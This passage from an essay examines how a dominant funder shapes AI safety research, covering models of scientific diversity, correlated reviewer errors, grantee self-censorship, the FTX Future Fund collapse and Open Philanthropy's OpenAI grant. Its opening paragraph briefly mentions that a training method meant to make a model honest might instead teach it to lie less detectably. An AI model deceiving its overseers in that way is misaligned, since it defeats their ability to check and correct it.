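Spreading people out can also be a mistake. Kitcher considers methods that achieve little without a critical mass of workers. If each of two methods would need the whole workforce to reach its potential, everyone should work on the better one. A funder that paid one researcher to pursue each of a hundred approaches might get nothing from any of them. Kitcher also assumes that people can recognise a correct answer. In AI safety they often cannot, because a training method that seems to make a model honest may only have trained it to lie in ways that are harder to detect.

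Kitcher imagines a philosopher-monarch who directs every scientist and never misjudges a theory. A dominant funder has some of that power but can make mistakes. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway, and they turned out to be right. A funder that backed only the better-supported theory would have funded none of them.

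### When well-connected researchers settle too early

Kitcher's chemists know which method is more promising. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used simulations to study researchers who have to learn this from one another. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his 2007 model with an example about doctors.

In one model, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often, but they don't know whether the new drug is better or worse. Each doctor starts with a random opinion and gives the preferred drug to a batch of patients. The doctors then see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their opinions using Bayes's rule. This repeats until they agree. If they all come to prefer the old drug, nobody collects any more data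 on the new one, so they never discover the mistake.

When every doctor sees every result, one unlucky batch of results can lead the whole group to abandon the better drug. If the doctors are instead arranged in a ring, and each sees only two neighbours' results, misleading results spread slowly, so someone is likely to keep using the better drug long enough to learn its value. Doctors in the ring take longer to agree, but they more often reach the right conclusion.

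*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) retells a real example from medicine that Zollman used. Researchers once debated whether acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. In 1954, a study by Palmer convinced them that bacteria could not live in the stomach. The study was flawed, but the acid theory held until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's work in the 1980s. This happened because nearly everyone believed one study, without a dominant funder causing it. If AI safety researchers made a similar mistake, the concentration of their funding would not by itself prove that the funder was to blame.

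Zollman's result holds only under narrow conditions. In his simulations the new drug succeeded 50.1% of the time, barely more than the old one. Rosenstock and her colleagues tried success rates up to 70%, groups of 4 to 100 researchers and batches of 1 to 6,000 trials. Fewer connections among researchers helped only when the group and the batches were small and the two drugs were nearly equal. Otherwise they only slowed the researchers down. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that variety matters on hard problems and does little on easy ones.

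AI safety looks more like a hard problem, because researchers struggle to compare rival approaches and the outcome they care most about, avoiding a catastrophe, gives them little data. But the field is no longer small, and nobody can say how close its options are in value. The model gives a reason to worry about early agreement but doesn't measure how likely it is. In the model, larger batches of data remove the danger, as does keeping researchers apart, so a funder could also help by paying for bigger studies.

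Experiments with people have had mixed results. Wu and O'Connor describe one by Derex and Boyd in which teams of six built new technologies on top of earlier ones. Teams whose members saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. But Mason and Watts found that low connectivity generally hurt groups solving problems together. The blog essay *Centralization and Scientific Progress* cites published research by Valentin Danchev and colleagues that found less replicable results in centralised scientific communities. Those communities are centralised because the same authors and methods recur, which can happen with any number of funders.

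Variety also has drawbacks. Researchers who keep testing a bad idea use up money and time, and a lasting split can leave half a field holding the wrong view. Wu and O'Connor add that companies with a stake in the outcome can exploit disagreement, as the tobacco industry did when it funded research on asbestos to cast doubt on smoking as a main cause of lung disease. An AI company could likewise support the safety researchers who are least worried about its products.

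### What shared errors cost

A funder worried about narrowness might consult more people. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose n judges estimate the value of a grant. Each judge's error averages zero and has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. To find the variance of their average, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, then divide by n²:

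[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] ÷ n² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If five judges err independently, their average has 0.2 of one judge's variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the figure is 0.68. Adding more judges barely helps, since even a hundred would leave 0.604. Two independent judges leave 0.5, so they do better than any number of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) makes the general point that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, five judges are equivalent to about one and a half independent judges.

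This also limits what a funder can learn from agreement among its reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated how many reviewers a funder needs using a formula that counts whatever the reviewers agree on as reliable. If reviewers share a mistaken belief, their scores will agree closely and still be wrong.

The calculation can be extended to funders of different sizes. Treat each funder as one judge and weight its opinion by its share of the money. The term 1/n then becomes the sum of the squared shares, H, which is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index divided by 10,000:

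σ² × (r + (1 − r)H)

For 2026, H is about 0.33. If the funders' errors were independent, the variance of the field's overall error would be about a third of one funder's. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, that fraction would be 0.73. Giving all thirteen funders equal shares would lower it only to 0.63, while halving the correlation to 0.3 with the original shares would lower it to 0.53. These correlations are illustrations rather than estimates, and real funders differ in skill. Still, by this calculation, a field could gain funders of more equal size and remain nearly as error-prone if the new funders thought like the old one.

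### How one funder could make a field more alike

A dominant funder can make researchers more alike through the problems it chooses to fund, even if no donor tries to steer them. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to start AI safety organisations and lists the initiatives it would like to fund, with amounts from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Founders can propose something else, although the programme automatically filters out ideas unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. But someone deciding whether to quit a job to start an organisation will notice which ideas the funder already wants to support. Comparing the list with what new organisations are working on in two years would give some idea of its influence, though some founders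 would have chosen those projects anyway.

Shared advice can also narrow the range of ideas that get funded. Suppose that five funders each have a 30% chance of spotting an unusual but excellent project. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 83%. If they all rely on one adviser who also has a 30% chance of spotting it, the chance stays at 30%. Coefficient Giving's staff advise dozens of other funders, so those funders could come to share the staff's blind spots.

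Some evaluators work for more than one funder. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz are among both the nine people SFF named as evaluators in 2025 and the fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates for Lightcone Commons. But most of Lightcone's evaluators were not among those SFF named.

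Recruitment can narrow a field before anyone applies for a research grant. Coefficient Giving supports the training programmes MATS and BlueDot Impact. In September 2026 it also transferred its own programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. A newcomer could take a BlueDot course, get a BlueDot grant and then apply to Coefficient Giving, learning at each step what this community considers a good project. Funders need such programmes because few people have the right skills, but the people who teach those skills also pass on their assumptions.

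When one funder dominates a field, applicants may copy what has already won money. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares Coefficient Giving's position in several fields to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, while acknowledging that AI safety has other funders. Sellers with one main customer tend to make what that customer likes. Similarly, a researcher with two equally good ideas has good reason to propose the one that resembles a past grant.

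Funders can copy one another too, and economists have a model of how this happens. In Zollman's example, people each draw three marbles from a bag and then take turns announcing whether they think it holds more red or blue. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first must have drawn mostly red, which cancels or outweighs your draw. The third would probably have said "red" whatever they drew. You sensibly say "red" as well, and so does everyone after you. The whole group can be wrong even though it drew mostly blue marbles. In laboratory versions, groups fail to make full use of what their members know.

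A small donor who sees that three respected funders have backed a group may copy them without knowing what evidence they had. Publishing lists of grants makes funders more transparent, but it also makes this copying easier. Publishing the reasons for grants would help, because later donors could then see the evidence as well as the decisions.

### How one funder could spread its bets

A large funder may also be better able than small ones to keep a field varied. Zollman describes exploration as a public good, because the person who tries an unlikely idea bears the burden while everyone learns from the result. A donor with $1 million may prefer a safe project and hope that somebody else will test the unlikely one. A funder that supplies half the field's money has more to gain from learning whether the idea works, because it will probably pay for the work that follows.

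Wu and O'Connor consider funding bodies one of the most promising ways to keep science varied. A funder could put most of its money into the approaches that look best and smaller sums into the others, with long grants to protect laboratories working on unpopular ideas. They think this is easier where one or a few funders dominate, because many separate funders would have to coordinate. But the funder has to recognise which neglected ideas deserve a chance, and experts often disagree about that. Wu and O'Connor suggest lotteries in such cases, perhaps with better odds for the favoured approaches.

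Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* simulates a field with a single central funder. Each point on a landscape represents a possible project, with similar projects close together and height showing the value of the result. When a grant ends, the scientist tries to move to the highest neighbouring point and competes with newcomers for more money. The funder can judge only projects within two steps of work that someone has already done.

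In Avin's simulation, a funder that picked the best projects it could see did worse over 50 years on a large landscape than one that chose at random. A funder that could see everything did best, so choosing on merit fails only when the funder's view is limited. Avin also tried splitting the grants equally between the best visible projects and a random choice of unfamiliar ones. This mix still had an advantage over choosing purely on merit when the funder could see four or five steps ahead.

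Avin ran each setting in these comparisons only five times and gave all the scientists equal skill, so a lottery could not do worse by passing over better scientists. But the simulation has one funder throughout, and its results change greatly with how that funder chooses. Concentrated funding therefore does not by itself determine how widely a field explores.

Open Philanthropy planned from early on to support several worldviews rather than give all its money to one. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. It explained that many comparisons between causes depend on questions that reasonable people answer differently, such as how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a human's. One of its main reasons for supporting several worldviews was deep uncertainty about which was right. Fear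 of failure was not a reason, since Open Philanthropy aimed to be neutral about risk.

A year or so later, Open Philanthropy described how this might work. It would divide its capital into buckets, one for each leading worldview, and spend each bucket on whatever best served that worldview. It could also model the worldviews as separate agents that strike deals, so that one gave up money when another had an outstanding opportunity. It warned that the process would need many deep judgement calls.

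This approach protects variety among causes, but it does much less for variety within AI safety. A bucket for people who care most about animals keeps funding farm animal welfare even if the staff become convinced that AI matters more. But someone who thinks interpretability research is a dead end and someone who has built a career on it may both care most about the distant future, so they would share a bucket. The same organisation also decides which worldviews count and how much money each one gets, so a belief that all its decision-makers share could affect every bucket.

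### How varied the funded work is

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round shows how much people can disagree about how to spend one donor's money. Three groups evaluated grants funded by Jaan Tallinn, with six people on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness tracks. The fund published what each track recommended for each of 88 grants.

The Main and Freedom tracks had similar amounts to give, $14.97 million and $13.99 million. Both recommended money for 46 of the grants, but often in very different amounts. Counting only the amount that both tracks recommended for each grant, they overlapped by about $4.5 million, less than a third of either track's total. Only the AI Policy Institute was among the five largest recommendations of both tracks. The Main Track recommended $12,000 for PIBBSS, which brings ideas from the study of biological and social systems into AI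 safety, and the Freedom Track recommended $1,002,000. For SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, the Main Track recommended $1,423,000 and the Freedom Track $77,000.

Some of these gaps may be larger than the actual disagreement. SFF's algorithm allocates money based on the value of each additional dollar, so one track may have given little to a group because another had already covered its needs. The tracks also had different themes, though evaluators often ignored those themes. The widest gap was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track. This gap is especially hard to interpret because two of the Main Track's evaluators, Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead the institute and may have recused themselves.

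Separate tracks also funded grants that averaging would have eliminated. SFF created an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, by averaging everyone's valuations. Of the $3.58 million it had to recommend, its largest choice was $676,000 for the research group FAR AI, much more than any single track gave. It recommended nothing for three grants that only the Fairness Track supported, including $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell. The Fairness Track deals with concerns closer to those that Raji accused safety donors of crowding out. Its share rose from 5% of the round in 2025 to 13% of the main round in 2026.

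Tallinn has therefore funded a fair amount of disagreement from one fortune by giving separate evaluators separate sums. A larger donor could copy this arrangement. Moskovitz's money in the 2026 round also went through three tracks, though it was a small part of what he gives to AI safety.

Funders describe quite different aims. Macroscopic supports work on AI welfare and on cooperation between AI systems. Astralis concentrates on Asia and Europe, and Schmidt Sciences on academic research. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, off-switches and other restrictions on AI. But these four sources account for at most about 15% of the total in Manifund's count for 2026, so the range of ideas that get funded depends far more on the variety within Coefficient Giving's own portfolio.

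The number of grants in that portfolio is a poor measure of its variety. Its main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025, but a hundred grants for similar work would add less variety than ten for rival approaches. Sorting the list by research approach and adding up the money for each could give a better measure. For 2026, the result would depend heavily on a few very large grants, including the one to Resolution, which the public list omits.

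Overlap between funders' grantees is also hard to interpret. SFF's 2025 recommendations include MATS, the RAND Corporation and the Tarbell Center, all of which have also had money from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. Two funders may have independently decided to support a group, which would be good evidence that it deserves support, or one may have followed the other. Knowing who gave first, and what the later funder had seen, would help distinguish these cases.

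Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that the field benefits from having diverse funders, and that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. It sometimes offers to match other donors' gifts to encourage more diverse funding. Having several donors makes a grantee less vulnerable if one leaves, but it broadens the range of ideas less if the other donors rely on Coefficient Giving's advice or fund only the same kind of project.

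A funder may narrow the range of ideas even when its grants are varied, because a list of grants leaves out ideas that researchers never proposed. An evaluator could ask researchers in a survey what they would work on with five years of unconditional funding, and compare the answers with their actual grant applications. A close match would suggest that funders had caused little narrowing at that stage. If many researchers named projects they had never dared to submit, that would be evidence of narrowing, and funders could use the answers as a starting list of neglected ideas.

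## How a dominant funder's mistakes are found or missed

Every funder misjudges some proposals. An error goes unchecked when nobody who can see it has both a reason and the power to correct it. A grantee may see that a programme is failing but be unable to change it, and may keep quiet because their income depends on the programme. The donors could change it at once, but they may never hear about the problem. When researchers don't submit daring proposals, the field loses their ideas and the funder loses a chance to test its judgement.

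### Mistakes and unlucky bets

A grant can fail without being a mistake, because a long shot can be worth taking. A decision is bad, even if it turns out well, when the funder ignored evidence it had or skipped a check that was cheap compared with the sum at stake.

To tell a mistake from bad luck, an outsider has to know what the funder expected when it made the grants. Suppose a programme officer gives each of ten grants a 90% chance of success, and five fail. If the forecasts were sound and the grants independent, five or more failures would have a chance of about 1 in 600, so the officer was almost certainly overconfident. If the officer had instead given each grant a 50% chance, the same five failures would be the expected number.

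### Four steps to a correction

Correcting a mistake usually takes four steps. Somebody detects it, those who know about it disclose enough for others to understand it, critics push for a correction, and someone with authority changes course. A funder's staff can sometimes skip the middle two by noticing a bad grant and quietly declining to renew it. But when the staff share the mistaken belief, the correction has to come from outside and needs all four steps. If outsiders dare to criticise only one in ten of the mistakes that staff miss, at most one in ten will be corrected this way, however open-minded the donors are.

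Mistakes in AI safety funding are slow to detect because it may take many years to learn whether a line of research helped keep powerful systems under control. The hardest mistakes to detect are rejections of good projects, because a project that nobody funds leaves no grantee, budget or papers for anyone to inspect, as a bad grant does. In a field with several large funders, one may back what another rejected, and the outcome then gives some idea of who was right. Coefficient Giving has no rival of similar size in AI safety, so many of its rejections will never be tested this way.

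Funders often disclose only the grantee's name and the amount. A critic who has only those facts can complain that a grant achieved little, but the funder can always answer that it was a long shot. Criticism also fails when the people who know most depend on the funder for their next grant. Even a well-known mistake can go uncorrected, since Tuna and Moskovitz do not have to answer their critics or act on what they say.

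### Evidence that people hold back

The best-known account of self-censorship in this field comes from Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, criticised the methods used to study human extinction and other existential risks. It went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom Cremer and Kemp chose because they expected them to be sceptical. According to *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, several senior figures tried to stop publication, mostly for fear of offending powerful funders. The dispute caused conflict for much of that year at Kemp's institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately worried about losing access to money from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. She and Kemp did not know whether the worry was justified.

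There was some reason to doubt that critics would lose funding. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism pointed out that Kemp's institute did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so the funder had no grant there to cut. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded that centre, responded to Cremer by offering to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. But even a mistaken fear can silence people, and the scholars who urged caution needed only a guess about how Open Philanthropy might react. People who hope for a first grant can also censor themselves.

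*Doing EA Better*, published in 2023 by an anonymous group called ConcernedEAs, said that many effective altruists probably agreed with much of its criticism but kept quiet to protect their careers and their chances of future funding. The group acknowledged that prominent funders had promised to welcome critics, but it still intended to stay anonymous until someone made a sacrifice to signal that deep criticism was safe.

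The critics' anonymity is sensible if they are right about the danger of criticizing openly, but it makes their claim hard to check. They argued that examples of suppressed criticism are rare because suppression keeps them from appearing. That may be true, but examples would also be rare if few people in the field had serious objections.

In 2026, Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, described a milder form of dependence. He had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Lewars acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he runs a fund that could gain if donors spread their money around. Most organisations also think about what their main customer wants, and they can ask what a funder would think without hiding any disagreement.

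Open Philanthropy's *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* describes a similar problem from the funder's side. When its staff suggest that an activity might be worthwhile, a grantee occasionally returns with a major proposal for it, despite knowing more than the staff do and believing it is a bad idea. A programme officer's casual remark can therefore come back months later as what seems to be an expert's independent advice. This is better evidence than the outsiders' accounts because a funder has little to gain from admitting the problem.

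### What surveys of grantees can measure

These accounts show that some people have held back, but not how many. Surveys cover more people, and GiveWell, which doesn't fund AI safety but shares its origins with Coefficient Giving, has run two anonymous ones. For the first, GiveWell (2025) wrote to 55 people from 40 organisations that it had investigated for possible grants. The 32 who replied rated their satisfaction with the process at 4.2 out of 5, and complained mainly about not knowing how long a decision would take or what would decide it.

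Only two of those replies came from organisations that had not received a grant. In the second survey, 80 of 122 people replied, but only five of the 22 whose investigations had ended without a grant did so, a response rate of 23% compared with 75% for everyone else. The people with most reason to think GiveWell had misjudged them were the least likely to answer, and the survey did not include applicants who never reached an investigation.

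Larger foundations have had mixed results. In Ford Foundation's *Closing the feedback loop*, grantees reported historically low pressure to change their priorities to win funding, though the foundation lagged behind its peers in responding to them. So a rich funder doesn't inevitably change its grantees' plans. But Ford's leaders, Darren Walker and Hilary Pennington, wrote in a collection from the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP) that complete honesty is "complicated" for organisations that receive grants.

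Open Philanthropy has also surveyed its grantees periodically and let them reply anonymously. Anonymity protects people less in a small field, where a detailed complaint about one project may identify its author. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of candour, because a grantee can be pleased with a polite and prompt programme officer while hiding a belief that the funder's whole strategy is wrong. High scores therefore do not contradict what Cremer and the anonymous critics reported.

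A survey could use randomised response to measure more directly how many grantees withhold serious criticism of the funder. Each grantee secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer "yes" regardless, and on tails they say honestly whether they withheld such criticism in the past year. Nobody can tell from a "yes" whether that person held back. If 60% of a large group say "yes", about 50 points come from grantees who flipped heads, and the other 10 come from the half who answered honestly. About 20% of grantees would therefore have withheld criticism.

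### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund is the field's most expensive example of a missed warning, which concerned the donor rather than a grant. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. When the fund launched in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year, and by September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). AI safety was among the causes it supported. The team wanted to run "bold and decisive tests" of new ways to give, such as letting outsiders choose grants. According to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute, the fund had made 262 grants and investments by June without disclosing the size of its endowment. Grantees who planned several years ahead were relying on the fund without knowing how much money it had.

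FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, with more than $8 billion of customers' money gone. The fund's staff resigned that day and warned that it would probably not honour its promises. Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had to abandon his studies in the philosophy of computer science, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics* (2023). ProPublica learned that another Bankman-Fried charity had suspended payments due in 2023 and 2024.

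In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people in its own fields who had lost promised FTX funding or wanted to set aside money they had already received so that it could go to FTX's creditors. It eventually recommended $753,162 to help individuals change careers, as well as separate grants to organisations. The help was welcome, but it also moved people who had had a second large funder back towards relying on Open Philanthropy.

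Some grantees had to give money back, and a charity could face a demand for the full amount of a grant even if it had spent the money as promised. A court-appointed examiner found that FTX's lawyers had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them (see the post *FTX Examiner Report*). Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022 (see Effective Ventures' *EV updates* for the terms).

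People who had worked with Bankman-Fried had doubted him for years. In April 2018, four executives at his trading firm, Alameda Research, called him to a meeting and asked him to resign. A document they wrote to plan the meeting accused him of gross negligence and of misreporting numbers, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. When he refused, they resigned, and about half of the 30 employees left too. Four people told the magazine that Alameda's co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund.

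Some leaders then gave the warnings less weight because they distrusted Mac Aulay after earlier quarrels at the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill reportedly treated the matter as one person's word against another's. One early employee kept quiet because Bankman-Fried had influence over jobs in the movement. TIME also heard that in 2019 the centre had looked into its ties with Alameda, and that MacAskill, an old friend of Bankman-Fried's, had conducted part of the inquiry. In 2022 organisations connected to MacAskill received more than $33 million from the fund.

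A former Alameda employee disagrees with this account in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. The writer calls Bankman-Fried a bad chief executive but recalls that he let staff warn job applicants away and did not make the writer sign an agreement to stay silent. The writer concedes that Alameda's poor bookkeeping was a clue to what followed, and would rather have routine checks on every donor than rely on people to notice warning signs.

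None of the early critics predicted the fraud. Lawyers hired by Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there had known of it, but the organisation did not publish the details of their investigation. Commenters on *A personal statement on FTX* argued about what the fund's advisers should have seen. One thought it unfair to expect them to outdo professional investors, who had also missed the fraud. Another replied that the advisers knew more about Bankman-Fried's character. Both points are reasonable. Together they suggest that the advisers could not have been expected to uncover an $8 billion fraud, but that people who had heard that a donor was dishonest and kept bad accounts had grounds to ask for proof of the money before hundreds of grantees came to depend on it.

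MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* recounts why he didn't discuss the affair at length until 2024. He drafted a statement soon after FTX collapsed, but his lawyers advised against publishing it. When he was ready to speak in March 2023, the investigators objected that he might influence other witnesses. A commenter on the piece made a point that applies to any field with a dominant funder. After a scandal, most charities have to satisfy many donors, whose worries roughly match the public's. Effective Ventures, the commenter argued, had only one donor important enough to threaten its survival, Open Philanthropy, which was close to being an insider.

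### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is harder to judge than FTX, where everyone now agrees that something went badly wrong. The grant gave OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory little more than a year old, $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other director, and visit about once a week.

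Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, according to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI without building it, received an eighth as much over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017).

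Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable laboratories largely on its technical advisers' views. So at least two of the advisers it relied on worked for the laboratory that stood to gain. Staff also consulted other organisations, and nobody has shown that the ties decided the outcome. The disclosure lets readers see that the judgement might have been biased, but finding out whether it was would have required someone without those ties to make it again.

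Part of the dispute is over what would have happened without the money. In the discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky considered it effectively certain that OpenAI would have started anyway. The participant thought the most likely difference was that OpenAI would have had to raise money before 2019, when it created a for-profit arm. A critic answered that research is partly luck and more money buys more attempts, like drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each when each has a 1% chance of being a winner.

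The comparison shows what the two sides would need to know to settle the matter. If OpenAI could already afford F draws, an extra 30 raise its chance of at least one winner by

0.99^F × (1 − 0.99³⁰)

The grant would add 26 percentage points with no other funding, about 9.5 with $100 million in other funding, and only 1.3 with $300 million. OpenAI's first backers had promised up to $1 billion, which would make the grant almost irrelevant, but promised money is worth less than money already received. The other participant also rejected the urn as a model, because investors often fund a laboratory on the strength of a good story and small signs of progress, before any breakthrough.

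Hoffman's objection was that OpenAI was mainly getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a serious safety venture. If he was right, the grant could have done harm by making the laboratory more attractive to cautious researchers, even if OpenAI didn't need the money. The benefits are just as hard to measure. The participant who defended the grant said that Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to tell what difference any one director makes.

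Open Philanthropy made one forecast that outsiders can check. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would fairly likely have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. OpenAI's influence since then supports that reasoning, so critics cannot fairly call the grant thoughtless. But that influence also means that any push the grant gave OpenAI, towards safety or towards speed, mattered more than a push to an obscure laboratory would have.

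The funder planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one if it considered renewing the grant after three years. It meant to ask whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's behaviour and whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk. Those were the right questions, but in answering them the funder would be judging the work of a board that included its own executive director.

### The Gates Foundation's teacher programme

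A dominant funder can learn that an expensive idea has failed if it has someone measure the results. In 2009 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation began a programme to improve teaching in three American school districts and four groups of charter schools. The sites rated teachers by observing lessons and tracking pupils' progress, and used the ratings to decide on training, pay and dismissals. The foundation asked the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research to find out whether the programme worked.

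*Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) compared the programme's sites with similar ones outside it and concluded that the programme had not achieved its goals for pupils' results or graduation, particularly for poor pupils from ethnic minorities. High-school English results improved in the charter schools and in Pittsburgh, but mathematics results in the charter schools' lower grades got worse.

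The sites' own ratings would have made the results look better. By the end, most sites rated only 1% or 2% of their teachers as ineffective, and the share in the top categories had kept rising. But Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated*, found little sign of better teaching on an independent measure, and some evidence that observers had become more generous in their ratings. An AI safety funder that counts its grantees' papers or trainees could be misled in the same way.

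Even this evaluation left room for argument. Three of the four states introduced their own rules on teacher evaluation during the programme, so many of the comparison schools were trying similar reforms, and the true effect could have been larger than the measured difference. But *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes*, in Education Next, argued that RAND's summary was too kind, since the full 587-page report contained results ranging from null to negative. RAND's team could only speculate about the causes. The sites had not fully carried out the plan, so the results could not show whether the idea itself was wrong.

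The foundation took years to correct its mistake. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Gutierrez, Weinberger and Engberg, 2016) reported interim estimates of the effect on pupils before Bill Gates announced, in October 2017, that the foundation would stop investing in new projects based on teacher ratings. By then the sites had spent $597 million. The foundation had paid $237 million of it, about 40%, and most of the rest came from the sites' own budgets and other public sources. A foundation can change its mind more easily than the public bodies it has persuaded, and many of the policies outlasted the grants because the schools liked them or because state law now required them.

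The Gates Foundation had three advantages in evaluating its schools programme that AI safety funders mostly lack. It could use test scores and graduation rates that existed before the programme, and the pupils finished school within a few years. It could also compare participating schools with similar ones that had not taken part, whereas there is no similar case to show what would have happened if Open Philanthropy had not funded OpenAI.

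### What Coefficient Giving has published about its mistakes

Coefficient Giving admits errors in public, and for years its website had a section called "Notable Lessons". A prominent recent example is Tuna's regret over the slow start on lead poisoning. She also told Stanford PACS that some of the organisation's science grants had stalled or failed to produce meaningful results. She named a success, the early support for David Baker, who later won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins, but none of the failures.

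Tuna had a decent reason not to name a failed project, since doing so could harm scientists who took a sensible risk at the funder's request. But outsiders learn very little from an unnamed failure, because they cannot see what the staff expected or whether the staff overlooked a warning. The delay on lead was easier to discuss because it embarrassed only the funder. To describe a bad AI safety grant honestly, the staff would often have to criticise a grantee they still know and may want to fund again.

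Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, advised its staff to tell grantees explicitly when a comment was only a passing thought, so that grantees would feel free to ignore it. It had also found other funders to be a good source of criticism. In AI safety, other funders are a weaker source of criticism than they appear, because many of them take advice from Coefficient Giving's staff and may have helped make the same mistake.

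### Errors in publicly funded science

Mistakes also last a long time in fields with many funders and public oversight. The acid theory of stomach ulcers lasted about thirty years. In 2015 a large team of psychologists reported the results of trying to repeat 100 published experiments. A statistically significant effect had appeared in 97% of the original studies but appeared in only 36% of the repeats. Some repeats may have missed real effects, but the gap was too wide for that to be the only cause. Peer reviewers had approved the original papers, and later researchers had built on many of them.

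These errors persisted mainly because few people had a reason to look for them. Journals preferred new findings, and a young scientist who spent two years checking a famous result could expect little credit. Young scientists also feared that the person whose work they challenged might review their next grant application. Public agencies can investigate fraud, but they seldom examine whether a whole line of honest research wasted money.

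An academic scientist with a salary and a laboratory can test a famous result without permission from whoever funded it. Psychologists who rechecked their field's findings also got money from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which had not paid for most of the research it was helping to check. Many people in AI safety care intensely about whether the field is on the right track, but a researcher who wanted to spend two years re-examining Coefficient Giving's early grants would need money and access to its records, and Coefficient Giving is the most likely source of both.

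## When research agendas follow the donor's preferences

Suppose a researcher asks Coefficient Giving to pay for a two-year study of its own early grants, and Coefficient Giving declines. The staff may think the study would achieve little because there is no agreed measure of success. Tuna or Moskovitz may dislike the idea. Or everyone may agree that the study is worthwhile and still not want it, because it would take up the donors' time, upset past grantees and give critics something to quote.

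Researchers get the same short rejection email whatever the donor's reason, but the right response depends on the reason. If the donor judged that the work would do too little good, that judgement can be wrong, and better evidence can change it. If the donor simply prefers to fund something else, evidence is unlikely to help. If the donor is concerned about their own time or reputation, the work is no less valuable, and another donor might not share those concerns.

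One way to tell whether a funder rejected a project on its merits or because of its donors' preferences is to ask whether its staff would encourage someone else to fund it. Staff could warmly recommend a project that their own donors found embarrassing, but they ought to warn other donors against one they thought useless. Outsiders can rarely apply this test, because rejections are private and the people who know the reasons usually work for the funder.

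Even an insider might struggle to tell whether a funding decision reflects a donor's personal preferences or their judgement about what would help AI safety. People who dislike a group tend to find its research less convincing, and a donor who fears bad publicity can sincerely say that a scandal would damage AI safety as a whole.

### How preferences reach the grants

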